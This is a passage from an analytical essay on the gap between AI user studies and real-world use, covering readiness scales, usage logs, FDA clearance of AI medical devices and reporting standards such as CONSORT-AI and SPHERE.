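The experts also suggest rehearsing a study with AI agents. This could be a cheap way to find a faulty task, although agents may not make the same mistakes as people. Phased rollouts are attractive because companies often can't give everyone a new tool at once. They provide a fair comparison only if the order in which people get the tool is unrelated to who would benefit. If the keenest teams go first, the comparison is skewed in the same way as one that relies on volunteers.

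None of these remedies solves every problem, and some conflict with each other. Training participants to the same level makes their results easier to compare, but it also makes the participants less like an untrained workforce. The interviews are better evidence of which problems researchers run into than of how much each one distorts a result. Only 16 of the 53 people the team approached took part, and just one worked for an AI company.

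### Performance now and after release

Even a perfectly run study can have the first problem in the table. One expert complained that people confuse two questions. A study usually addresses "how good are people at using AIs for this task right now?", but someone deciding whether to release a model may need to know how well people will do after several years of practice with it.

Suppose that, before a model's release, 20% of people complete a difficult task without AI and 30% complete it with the model, a gain of 10 percentage points. Two years later, 50% of practised users can complete it with the same model, but 35% of people can complete it with other tools. The gain is now 30 points over the original rate without AI, and 15 points over the current rate with other tools.

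All three figures are correct. The 10 points apply to new users, the 30 points measure how far practised users have moved from the original starting point, and the 15 points measure what the model still adds once other tools are available. If the task is a step in planning an attack, a company that treats 10 points as a forecast could badly underestimate the danger. Comparing each new model only with the last one can also hide the change, which one expert called a "boiling frog" problem. If each of five releases adds 5 points, no single comparison will look alarming, but the total is 25.

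A six-month workplace study doesn't show how well people will eventually use an AI tool, because they go on learning after it ends. Researchers could recruit some experienced users, or train some of the novices, and report each group's results separately. This would show how much skill matters today. It still wouldn't include techniques nobody has invented yet, so a forecast would need an explicit assumption about further learning.

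### The case for more evaluation in use

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) think evaluators rely far too much on testing models without people. Benchmarks mostly measure what they call first-order effects, an AI system's immediate output, rather than second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of using it.

The number of chatbot mistakes that get through depends on how many users catch, as well as on the chatbot's error rate. If 110 of 1,000 answers (11%) contain a mistake, users who catch 90% of the mistakes let 11 through, while users who catch 30% let 77 through, even though the chatbot's benchmark score is the same. The earlier studies of exam questions and symptoms support this argument, since users scored lower than the models did.

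Schwartz and colleagues propose having hundreds or thousands of people use AI systems in a simulated environment over several days or weeks. Repeated sessions would reveal some of the learning that a one-hour study misses. They call this "field testing", but people wouldn't be doing their own work, as they would in an ordinary field study. They also want researchers to use random assignment and blinding. Blinding could work when comparing two chatbots, but not when one group has no chatbot. They acknowledge that such research is slower and more expensive than benchmarking, and that answers from thousands of people don't automatically explain effects on whole workforces or schools.

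Two of its authors, Schwartz and Waters, have since developed the idea into FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes standing panels of people who would work through set scenarios remotely and annotate their own sessions, noting where they got confused, worked around the AI or gave up. Researchers would run the same scenarios through scripted chatbot sessions and compare the two. Organisations could pay for trials of tools they were considering instead of building their own laboratories. The paper reports no trial results.

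### What remote panels would reproduce

FRAME's panels would capture differences in how people phrase requests and in when they stop trusting or using an answer. The organisers could also recruit specialists, such as nurses or civil servants. A large panel drawn from many employers would not depend on a single company, and using the same scenarios for several tools would make the tools easier to compare.

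The panels would reproduce much less of the workplace. To protect private data, FRAME would recreate an organisation's work with stand-in ("proxy") tasks instead of observing its staff. Schwartz and Waters describe this as evaluation "in situ" (in its natural place), but a nurse doing an invented task at home has no patient waiting and no colleague who has to accept the result. Panellists would also report on themselves, which raises the same problem as the department's diaries.

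In the paper's example of a transport company, a panel of dispatchers could test whether people notice when an AI sends a lorry by an impossible route, and how long they take to correct the mistake. But the paper also lists complaints and appeals among the things FRAME might track. A panel working with invented passengers can't measure these, because nobody actually misses a train or has a reason to complain.

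A pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used such tasks. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven AI applications to it. In the part called field testing, which NIST defines as use under "pseudo-real world conditions", participants were told, for example, to suppose they wanted to plan a meal. NIST (2025) then asked how likely they were to cook it. This measures intention, and people do not always cook the meals they intend to.

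In another part of the pilot, testers tried to make a chatbot reveal the plot of a television series, as a stand-in for private or dangerous information. This is safe and cheap, but it is informative only if software that protects a plot well also protects a customer's bank details well. Schwartz and Waters accept that an unchecked proxy can mislead, so researchers would have to test that link.

Panels could become somewhat more realistic without moving into an office. Haduong (2025), in *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions*, argues that simple changes to a task's setting and incentives make people more absorbed in it, which makes their behaviour more realistic. She also studied performance pressure, which laboratory studies usually leave out. FRAME could add a deadline or a bonus for good work. Adding an employer would be harder, and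 that was the best predictor of use that Dillon and colleagues found. A good test would be to run a panel on a tool that several companies are about to adopt, then check whether the panel's results predicted where staff stopped using the tool.

### What usage logs leave out

Researchers who use usage logs don't have to invent tasks or ask people to keep diaries. In a later report from June, Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. That result would be hard to reproduce with a panel.

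A usage log usually has no comparison group and no measure of benefit. It may show that someone asked a chatbot for a report, but not how long the report would otherwise have taken or whether a colleague accepted it. It also covers only one product, so a person who disappears from the log may have stopped using AI or switched to a rival.

Anthropic tried to fill part of the gap by linking usage data to a survey of about 9,700 people, 86% of whom said AI made them faster. The company excluded people with fewer than five sessions, which would remove many who had found Claude useless. About 30% of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. Self-reported speed can also be wrong, as in METR's first trial, where developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

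Random assignment can supply the missing comparison group. Dillon and colleagues used software logs to compare workers who had been offered Copilot with those who had not, and found that the offer reduced time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. For workers who became regular users because of the offer, the reduction was about 3.6 hours. But the logs didn't include the content of anyone's work. Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up a clear measure of productivity to study a broad range of workers.

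The UK Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same tool and found small time savings on most kinds of task, but no evidence that these had made staff more productive. It also took part in a larger trial, the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, which gave licences to 20,000 employees. Microsoft reports that this trial saved users an average of 26 minutes a day and presents the result as a "productivity boost". Both findings could be true, because people may or may not use the time they save to do more work.

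## How unreported differences distort judgements of readiness

A manager at a bank who reads that an AI assistant saved civil servants 26 minutes a day still has to decide whether it is ready for use at the bank. Engineers who buy spacecraft parts or weapons use formal scales to make a similar decision. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), using immature technologies has delayed major programmes and increased their costs.

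### Technology and human readiness levels

NASA grades technologies from level 1, when researchers have only observed a basic principle, to level 9, when the technology has worked on an actual mission. *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide* (Beauchamp and Frerking, 2023) distinguishes the environments where engineers test them. In a laboratory environment, engineers find out whether the technology works at all, ignoring the conditions it will meet later. A relevant environment reproduces the part of those conditions that most stresses whatever is new. The operational environment is where the finished product will work, such as orbit or the surface of Mars.

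Beauchamp and Frerking give the example of a camera system that helps a spacecraft land by comparing the ground below with a map. In 2007, researchers ran the software on images that a rocket had recorded earlier, which put the system at level 4. By 2013 they had a prototype that worked fast enough in the laboratory (level 5), and in 2015 they flew it over varied terrain in a helicopter (level 6). That same year it guided a rocket to precise landings on Earth (level 7). It reached level 9 in 2021, when it helped a rover land on Mars.

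A helicopter flight is very different from a descent to Mars, but it tested whether the system could recognise the ground while moving. Engineers can choose such a test only if they have a theory of what might go wrong. Hammond made the same point about choosing mazes for rats.

The terms "relevant environment" and "operational environment" are easy to confuse. NASA's summary table *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* defines level 6 as a demonstration in an operational environment but describes it as a test in a relevant one. In a version from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, a realistic laboratory or simulated operation is enough for level 6, and the operational environment isn't required until level 7.

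A technology can also work well and still be too hard for people to use. *Understanding Human Readiness Levels* (Salazar, See and colleagues) describes a second scale that covers this problem. It became a US standard, ANSI/HFES 400, in 2021. *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)* (Steelman and Handley) lists its nine levels, and the table compares levels 4 to 9 with NASA's.

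| Level | Technology readiness | Human readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | Researchers model the design and test parts of the task |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | People try prototypes in simulations of parts of the task |
| 6 | A prototype system works in a relevant environment | The mature design works in a realistic simulation or the actual environment |
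| 7 | A prototype works in the operational environment | Representative users test the design in the operational environment |
| 8 | The final system passes its tests | Representative users test the completed system in actual operations |
| 9 | The system succeeds on a mission | The system succeeds in all its intended conditions, and someone monitors how people perform |

HFES (2023), the society of human-factors specialists behind the standard, published a clarification for public comment. Under its wording, researchers may test early designs on students, retired operators or the design team, but must involve representative users from level 5 upwards. By that rule, an experiment with crowd workers could not put a tool for loan officers at level 5.

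NASA has removed software from its guide, so applying its levels to an AI tool is only an analogy. The human readiness scale suits such tools better. Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards* describes an engineer who has applied it to four US Army software systems.

### From an omitted detail to a skipped trial

Under NASA's procedure, a technology passes a level only if the answer to every question is yes and someone can produce evidence for each answer. If nobody recorded whether a test met a requirement, the technology stays at the lower level. People who read an abstract have no such rule and may assume that any details missing from it match what is normal at their own workplace.

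Suppose the abstract of the notebook study says, accurately, that practitioners used the fairness toolkit on a "real-world task" but omits that each worked alone for an hour on school records. The bank manager pictures a team building a model for actual use and rates the toolkit at level 7 for human readiness, although the study supports level 5 at most. The manager then skips a local trial because it seems to repeat work already done.

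A fairly small change in confidence can tip the decision. Suppose a trial costs £20,000 and would reliably reveal a failure, while adopting a toolkit that fails costs £150,000. The trial is worth its cost if the chance of failure is above about 13%. A manager who believes that teams like the bank's have already used the toolkit successfully might put the chance at 10%, for an expected loss of £15,000, and skip the trial. A manager who knows about the hour with school records might put it at 50%, for an expected loss of £75,000, and run the trial.

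Berman and colleagues documented the start of this chain (the missing details and the "real world" wording), but they studied publications, not their readers, so the later steps are a plausible inference. The closest evidence is Morabito and colleagues' finding that the description people read affects how they rate a language model. Readers also sometimes describe a study as more realistic than it was, as Yesil Science did when it called a trial with written cases a test in clinical workflows.

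Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by showing buyers one of two abstracts for the same study and asking whether they would want a trial before buying. One abstract would describe "a real-world task" and the other "a one-hour task on school records".

### Regrading the notebook study

Some omitted facts would not change the manager's grade. The table applies the facts from the study by Deng and colleagues to a credit team at the bank.

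| Fact | Effect on the human readiness level |
|---|---|
| Participants were practitioners new to fairness toolkits | Supports level 5 if the bank's staff are newcomers too |
| The data were school records | Weakens the case for level 5, since credit data may cause other problems |
| Each person worked alone, for an hour at most with the toolkits | Rules out level 7 |
| Nobody had to approve or release the model | Rules out level 7 and leaves a major risk untested |
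| A researcher was watching | Probably doesn't change the level |

To reach level 6, the researchers could have simulated a credit team with messy loan data, a deadline and a reviewer who might reject a change to the model. The simulation would need to include whatever is most likely to stop the toolkit from making lending fairer, but it wouldn't need to look like a bank.

The readiness level also depends on the intended use. Beauchamp and Frerking stress that a level is always relative to a set of requirements, since a technology may be ready for Earth orbit but not for Mars. For a toolkit meant for newcomers trying out software alone, the same session might justify level 7. A report that gives only "level 7" can therefore leave out as much as one that says only "real world".

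Another NASA rule is that a system's level can be no higher than that of its least mature new part. At the bank, the system would consist of the toolkit, the analysts who use it and the managers who approve their models. The code may be mature, and the analysts may cope after some practice. But if nobody has tested whether a manager would delay an unfair model, the whole system gets a low level.

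*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar argument about model tests that don't involve users. It compares evaluating a model to judging whether a glass is good, which depends on whether you want to give a toddler a drink or serve wine to your boss. Researchers often evaluate a model to learn which way of building models is better, whereas a buyer wants to predict what will happen in one place.

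A review of 200 conference papers found that most of the common measures hardly distinguished between different kinds of mistake. A bank that reads that a model is "95% accurate" can't tell whether the errors are good loans refused or bad loans granted, which could cost it very different amounts. The papers also seldom included examples of their models' mistakes.

### Results that are too good or too bad

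When a study doesn't report how its conditions differed from real work, readers may overestimate or underestimate a tool's readiness. Keen volunteers can inflate a result, but poor training, an old model or having only an hour to learn the tool can make it look worse than it would at work. Beauchamp and Frerking report both kinds of error at NASA, where technologists over-estimated readiness and flight projects were too cautious.

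Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a tool would save the bank's analysts 15% of their time. A study recruits enthusiasts, which adds 8 percentage points to the measured saving, and gives them only an hour of practice, which subtracts 8. The reported saving is 15%, which is correct by luck. If the paper mentions the enthusiasts but not the short practice, a careful reader may subtract 8 points and expect only 7%. Partial reporting can therefore mislead a careful reader more than no reporting, although reporting both facts would be best.

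How outdated a model is can be measured more easily than enthusiasm, because researchers can compare the model in a paper with others available at the time. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) made this comparison in *Frontier Lag* for papers published since 2022 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They used a language model to sort 112,303 search results and found 18,574 suitable papers, including some that tested models without any users.

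The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of the test. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap between tested and available models grew by about 4 points a year. GPT-4o, from 2024, was still the most common model in papers from early 2026.

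The size of the gap is uncertain, largely because most papers don't report when testing took place. Only 18% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave a testing date. For the rest, they assumed in their main analysis that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. If the assumed delay is a year instead, the median gap falls to 3.8 points. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.5 points.

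Readers of abstracts would often miss the problem. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew a conclusion about AI in general rather than about the models tested. Some models can spend extra time reasoning before they answer, which often improves their results, but only 2.2% of abstracts about such models, and 21% of the full papers, mentioned whether this feature was on.

Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers with negative conclusions had tested models further behind the best available, as we would expect if old models explained many disappointing results. The models in negative papers were instead 0.29 points closer to the best available than those in positive papers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models, so some of the failures may well be out of date.

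A newer model may also help people less than its benchmark score suggests. In the study by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o's lead over the smaller Llama model shrank when people used them. A manager who reads a poor result for a 2024 chatbot has good reason to try a current one, but shouldn't assume that users' results will improve as much as the benchmark scores have.

### What clearance of a medical device establishes

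Hospitals can consult decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as well as published studies, because the FDA reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, August 2026) reports a search for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

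| Evidence | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance or approval | 1,357 | 100% |
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| A trial with a patient-centred main outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured something less direct than patient-centred outcomes (which include death, serious illness and quality of life), such as diagnostic accuracy, and three measured effects on workflow. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe all 34 trials as prospective, but they class four as retrospective in their table. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

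Companies may still have tested the other 1,323 devices. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) reports on an analysis that found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 devices. An earlier count reported by MedTech Dive found 148 devices with prospective testing, 22 of them in randomised trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trial registrations in the FDA's device summaries, so they would miss unregistered studies and probably many trials that began after clearance. The figure of 34 is best read as a count of trials a hospital could trace from the official record.

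Most AI devices reach the US market through a process called 510(k), including 668 of the 691 in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. The manufacturer must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, which doesn't require a prospective trial. The existing device may have been cleared the same way, so a chain of clearances can rest on very little clinical evidence, though the process seems reasonable for a small change to a familiar product. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of the devices it reviewed reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to an earlier device.

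Abulibdeh and colleagues give several reasons why people treat clearance as evidence of more than this. Investors value start-ups by whether they have clearance, and insurers may pay for cleared devices without evidence that patients benefit. Countries that can't easily test devices themselves rely on the American decision, although their patients and clinics may be very different. New drugs need clinical trials to show that they work, so patients and doctors could easily assume that a cleared device has passed one too.

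Recalls provide some evidence that missing tests matter. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. Other differences between the devices could still explain part of this. Recalls also reveal only some failures, because a device that works as designed but doesn't help patients may never be recalled.

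Clearance is still useful, and some devices may not need a trial that measures patients' outcomes. Software that measures an organ on a scan, for example, may only need to be accurate. Abulibdeh and colleagues also didn't examine devices without AI, so they can't say whether the lack of evidence is specific to AI.

They propose that every device should go through trials with at least 2,000 patients after clearance, measuring outcomes that matter to patients. This would be much better than three devices in 1,357, but it might not be enough. Detecting differences in rare events, such as deaths in primary care, takes far larger trials, as Agweyu and colleagues point out. A smaller trial could find no difference because too few people died, and a hospital might then misread that result as well.

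### Why pilots help only some buyers

A manager could reply that nobody buys software because of one paper and that sensible buyers run a pilot, as some organisations do. Microsoft and Accenture ran their trials of GitHub Copilot partly to decide whether to adopt it, and the UK Department for Business and Trade tested its assistant on 1,000 staff. A good pilot can show a buyer that a study was too optimistic before the mistake becomes expensive.

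But a pilot can't correct an overly pessimistic result if the buyer never tries the tool. Managers choose what to test partly from published evidence, and Berman and colleagues point out that for most such choices, only public documents are available. If a study made a tool look useless by giving people ten minutes of training, managers may never test it. Reading more papers helps only if they don't all have the same fault. Ten studies of newcomers working alone provide little evidence of how a team would do after six months.

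Pilots are also imprecise. Accenture's trial had 320 developers and still couldn't establish whether Copilot increased or reduced the amount of work they completed. A bank that runs a pilot with 30 analysts will learn even less about the size of any saving, though it can find out whether the software runs on its computers. Larger published studies are still useful for estimating the saving, provided they report enough for the bank to judge whether the estimate applies.

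Some tools spread widely before anyone outside the supplier has examined them properly. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an independent evaluation of a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system missed 67% of patients with sepsis and produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. These results show that wide adoption is poor evidence of careful testing, though they don't establish how many hospitals had run pilots or what those pilots measured.

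A pilot is most useful when the buyer knows what earlier studies left out. If the bank manager asks 30 analysts to try the fairness toolkit for an hour each, the pilot will mostly repeat the notebook study. Asking two credit teams to take a model all the way through approval would involve fewer people, but it would test the steps the study omitted.

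## What a study report should say about its distance from actual use

The bank manager can plan a pilot around the steps that earlier studies omitted only if the study reports list those steps. Berman and colleagues recommend that researchers studying responsible-AI tools name the aspects of practice that a study imitates, instead of calling it "real world", and describe the participants and any training or support they received. They also recommend that researchers set out a theory of change, meaning the causal steps by which use of the tool is supposed to produce a benefit, and limit their claims to the practice and context they studied.

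### A theory of change for dataset documentation

Berman and colleagues illustrate a theory of change with a template on which data scientists record what a dataset contains. One goal of such a template is to stop people from using the dataset for unsuitable tasks. The theory is that practitioners will train models only on suitable data if the people who document datasets record the relevant characteristics and practitioners read the documentation before choosing a dataset.

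A one-hour study of the template can test whether people fill it in properly, but not whether anyone reads it six months later. Writing the theory down makes this limit obvious and helps researchers find other influences on the result. For example, someone who knows the subject well may record problems that a newcomer would overlook, so a study with experts could make the template look better than it would in ordinary use.

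Berman and colleagues also mention the influence of whether practitioners have an alternative dataset. This seems to reveal a missing step in the theory. A practitioner with a deadline and no other data may read a warning and use the dataset anyway, in which case both conditions would hold but the conclusion would be false. The theory needs a third condition, that practitioners act on what they read.

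Suppose that without the template, practitioners at a company would misuse 100 datasets a year. With it, the documentation contains the relevant warning for 80 of those datasets, practitioners read 40 of the warnings, and they choose other data in 10 cases. The template prevents 10 misuses, although a usability study could truthfully report that people filled it in correctly 80% of the time. Raising that rate to 90% would prevent about one more misuse, while getting practitioners to act on half of the warnings they read, instead of a quarter, would prevent another ten.

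For each step, Berman and colleagues want researchers to ask how much of a tool's apparent success comes from its surroundings, such as pressure from management or a workplace that already cares about ethics. They recommend studying teams as well as individuals, and several workplaces instead of one. They expect a long study of this kind to have weak internal validity, because many other things could affect the result. That is too pessimistic, since a company could choose at random which teams get the template first, much as Microsoft and Accenture did when they tested GitHub Copilot on their developers.

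Deciding what to measure would be harder. Researchers have no agreed way to count misused datasets, and Berman and colleagues warn that a narrow measure can miss its target, as when school tests measure test-taking skill more than learning. When a study can't account for every influence, they suggest looking for workplace features that predict whether people will use the tool effectively. For a fairness toolkit, one such feature might be whether a data scientist can delay a release. A manager could check that at the bank without knowing how large the toolkit's effect is.

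### What existing standards require

Other fields have had reporting standards for years. In medicine, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) introduced CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the usual checklist for randomised trial reports. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for smaller, earlier studies in which clinicians use an AI system with actual patients. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short card for describing how researchers evaluated an AI system that people use through an interface. The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* apply to trials in any field.

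Three older instruments come from fields other than AI. Medical researchers use PRECIS-2, which Kirsty Loudon and colleagues published in 2015, to score how close a planned trial is to usual care. In 2017, the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every paper include a "constraints on generality" statement. The US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse reviews studies of teaching methods and publishes its verdicts for schools.

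| Standard | What it covers about the gap between study and use |
|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | Intended users, the version of the AI, the expertise users needed and how its output affected decisions |
| DECIDE-AI | How the researchers recruited and trained users, how the AI fitted into the work, and whether the results support the intended use |
| 33 guidelines for AI trials | The target population, the study setting and cases where readers should not apply the findings |
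| SPHERE | What the researchers evaluated, how, with whom, for how long and how they checked their methods |
| PRECIS-2 | A score from 1 to 5 for closeness to usual care on each of nine aspects of a trial |
| Constraints on generality | The people, materials and procedures to which the authors expect the finding to apply, with reasons |
| What Works Clearinghouse | Mainly whether a study shows that the teaching method caused the result, as judged by outside reviewers |

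CONSORT-AI requires authors to report any difference between how people were meant to use the AI's output and how they used it. In the Kenyan clinics, this would include the alerts that clinical officers ignored. But the requirement covers only departures from the trial's own plan, not differences between the trial site and other hospitals. The checklist has a single line on whether the findings apply elsewhere, and it doesn't specify which differences to discuss, so an author could satisfy it with one vague sentence.

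DECIDE-AI comes closer because it requires authors to describe both the intended users and the people who took part, then discuss whether the results support the intended use. The checklist is reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025). The mouth-sore classifier DoctOral-AI was meant for remote areas but tested on specialists, a mismatch that authors following the checklist could hardly overlook.

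The guidelines for AI trials have the strictest rules about claims. The title should name the population, the tool and the comparison, and the abstract should state whether the trial is a proof of concept or concerns efficacy, effectiveness or implementation. A table lists the conclusions each kind of validity supports. If internal validity is good, authors may say that access to the AI changed the outcome during the study, but not that the effect will last. If external validity is good, they may extend the result to the people, tasks and settings they specified, but not, without further evidence, to places where supervision, incentives or risks are substantially different.

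*Principles and Guidelines* also supplies a template for a well-limited claim. METR's first trial fits it easily, as this illustration shows:

> Sixteen experienced open-source developers working on their own projects took an estimated 19% longer per task (95% interval 2% to 39%) when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools than when they worked without AI. Applying this result to other developers, projects or tools requires more evidence.

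According to *Principles and Guidelines*, a claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond the evidence. This is a sensible test for randomised trials, the only studies the guidelines cover. But it would wrongly reject many findings from think-aloud sessions, which usually have no comparison group and no estimate of an effect. One such finding is the mistake with sensitive columns that Deng and colleagues observed.

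SPHERE does cover small studies. Ma and colleagues fill in a sample card for AngleKindling, a system that suggests story angles to journalists. In under a hundred words, a reader learns that 12 professional journalists in the United States tried it for up to an hour, compared it with another tool and were paid $30. The card doesn't record whether they worked on their own stories or had a deadline, and none of SPHERE's questions would elicit this.

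Ma and colleagues used the card to review 39 papers about systems built on language models. Only two reported on people using the released system in daily life, one for three days and the other for more than six months. Only five included more than 30 participants. Of the 13 papers from language-processing conferences that included user tests, three had participants who were experts in the relevant field. Many of the others relied on students and crowd workers or didn't describe their users.

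*ECOVAL* (Kieffer, Sangiorgi and Vanderdonckt, 2015) already scored realism, rating a usability test as low, medium or high on six dimensions: signals (such as noise and heat), physical objects, the device, the user interface, the task and the participants' behaviour. The case study was a mobile system for workers on a production line that coats steel with molten zinc, where the surroundings could easily affect whether someone can use a device. The notebook session would score high for its device and user interface, because participants used the actual software on a computer. But no dimension covers whether a manager would let the data scientist change the model.

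### Which way the error goes

None of these standards requires authors to say, for each difference between the study and actual use, whether it probably makes the tool look better or worse than it is, and what their evidence is. A buyer needs to know this. Two trials could each report a 20% time saving and each score 2 on one aspect of PRECIS-2, one because it recruited enthusiasts and the other because it gave people only ten minutes of training. The buyer should probably expect a saving of less than 20% from the first tool and more than 20% from the second, even though the scores are the same.

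Authors who follow STROBE, a checklist for observational studies in medicine, already have to discuss the direction and size of any potential bias. That item mainly concerns errors within a study, but authors could also discuss in which direction, and by how much, differences between the study and the setting of use might shift the results.

A study report should first name the setting its claims are about, and too few do. An appendix to *REFORMS*, a set of recommendations for research that uses machine learning, collects earlier reviews of reporting. In one, readers could confidently identify the population a claim was about in only 9 of 32 papers from a leading sociology journal. Another review covered 152 papers on models that predict patients' diagnoses or outcomes. Eighty-six of them recommended using the model in clinical practice, but 74 of those had not tested it on outside data in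 the same paper.

### A gap statement for the notebook study

The table below illustrates what authors could add to a study report. It uses facts from the study by Deng and colleagues, who did not write the table and made no claim about banks. It assumes that a bank's credit team would use a fairness toolkit, and it addresses only the conclusion that the toolkit would help the team release fairer models.

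| | In the study | At the bank | Likely error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Eleven volunteers, new to fairness toolkits | Staff who are told to do the work and gain experience | Too favourable because they volunteered, too unfavourable because they were new | None |
| Task | Choosing pupils for tutoring, with a public dataset | Deciding on loans, with the bank's own records | Too favourable, because someone had already chosen the data and the question | Indirect: a medical team had to redefine its problem partway through |
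| Tool | Two toolkits with the documentation of the time | Later versions, probably with an AI coding assistant | Unknown | None |
| Outcome | What participants said and did, and whether their code ran | Whether lending becomes fairer | Too favourable, if readers treat working code as success | Seven participants removed or ignored sensitive columns |
| Setting | One person, with a researcher watching | A team and a manager who can refuse changes | Probably too favourable | Ten participants said their workplaces would adopt only a toolkit that fitted their workflow |
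| Time | An hour set aside for fairness | Months, with competing deadlines | Too unfavourable because of little practice, too favourable because of the protected time | Indirect: in a survey, 14 of 24 practitioners would look for the fastest solution |

Subtracting the unfavourable entries in the table from the favourable ones does not give a verdict, because nobody has measured how large any of these errors are. One entry could outweigh all the others if, for example, the manager at the bank refuses every change to a model, since the toolkit will then achieve nothing, however skilled the staff become.

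The evidence column is useful partly because it is thin. Readers can see that the study has only an argument about volunteers, and not even an argument about newer versions of the tool. An AI coding assistant would make the toolkit easier to get running, but it might either warn newcomers about removing sensitive columns or help them remove those columns faster.

The directions also depend on the conclusion. If the claim is that newcomers can get the toolkit running, the watching researcher might matter more than the manager, because participants may persist longer when watched. A paper with two main conclusions may therefore need two statements, with the same description of the study in both.

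Once authors have made such a table, it is fairly easy to replace a "real world" sentence. Suppose the original is "Practitioners evaluated two fairness toolkits on a real-world task." The following version, also an illustration, makes claims that the study supports:

> Eleven practitioners new to fairness toolkits each spent up to an hour exploring two of them on public school records, working without colleagues while a researcher watched. Most copied code from the tutorials, and seven tried to make their model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive columns, which is unreliable. We expect newcomers to copy code at work too, because participants said they would. We do not know how often a colleague would catch the mistake with the columns. We also did not test whether either toolkit makes a team's released models fairer.

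Unlike the original sentence, the prediction about copying gives a manager something specific to disagree with. For example, the bank may have someone review all copied code.

### Whether checklists change what authors report

A gap statement would be another reporting requirement, and evidence from medicine suggests that such requirements help somewhat. Liu and colleagues credit the original CONSORT checklist with a substantial improvement in trial reports since 1996. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, examined 65 AI trials published after CONSORT-AI and counted how many of its items, including those from the general checklist, each trial reported.

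| Guideline the authors said they used | Trials | Median share of items reported |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | 10 | 96% |
| The general CONSORT checklist only | 9 | 92% |
| Another version of CONSORT | 5 | 90% |
| None | 41 | 84% |

Careful authors may be more likely both to use a checklist and to report everything, so the checklist may not have caused the whole difference of 12 percentage points. A comparison between journals supports this. Trials in journals that required the general checklist reported a median of 86% of the AI-specific items, compared with 79% in journals that required no guideline. The general checklist doesn't contain those items, so stricter editors or more experienced authors are a more likely explanation for that gap.

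Reporting also varied by item. Every trial reported how the AI's output contributed to decisions, but only 20% reported which version of the AI the researchers had used. The version takes a few words to report, and without it a hospital can't tell whether it is buying the same product. A high total can therefore hide an important omission, and it doesn't show whether a report gives enough detail on each item for a buyer to use.

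Publishing a checklist seems to achieve little by itself. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues scored 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease, against the DECIDE-AI checklist, which came out in May 2022. On average, the studies reported 84.7% of the generic items, such as objectives and funding, but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones. None mentioned the checklist. Based on the review's scores for individual studies, the nine that appeared before May 2022 averaged 8.2 of the 28 AI-specific points, and the nine that appeared after that month averaged 8.4.

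This isn't a fair test of DECIDE-AI, because authors probably wrote some of the later papers before it existed. Several of the studies also mainly tested algorithms on eye scans, so questions about users' training may hardly have applied. But it does suggest that authors won't adopt a checklist just because it is available. Of the 52 journals in the review by Martindale and colleagues, two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it. The only two trials in journals that required it reported every item, which is encouraging, but two trials are far too few to draw a conclusion from.

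A checklist might also improve the next study. Ma and colleagues asked two researchers how they would improve an evaluation they had published, then had them fill in a SPHERE card and asked again. After completing the card, both discussed adding a long-term study of their system in use. The change is in the right direction, but only two people took part, and either might have had the same idea when asked again, even without the card.

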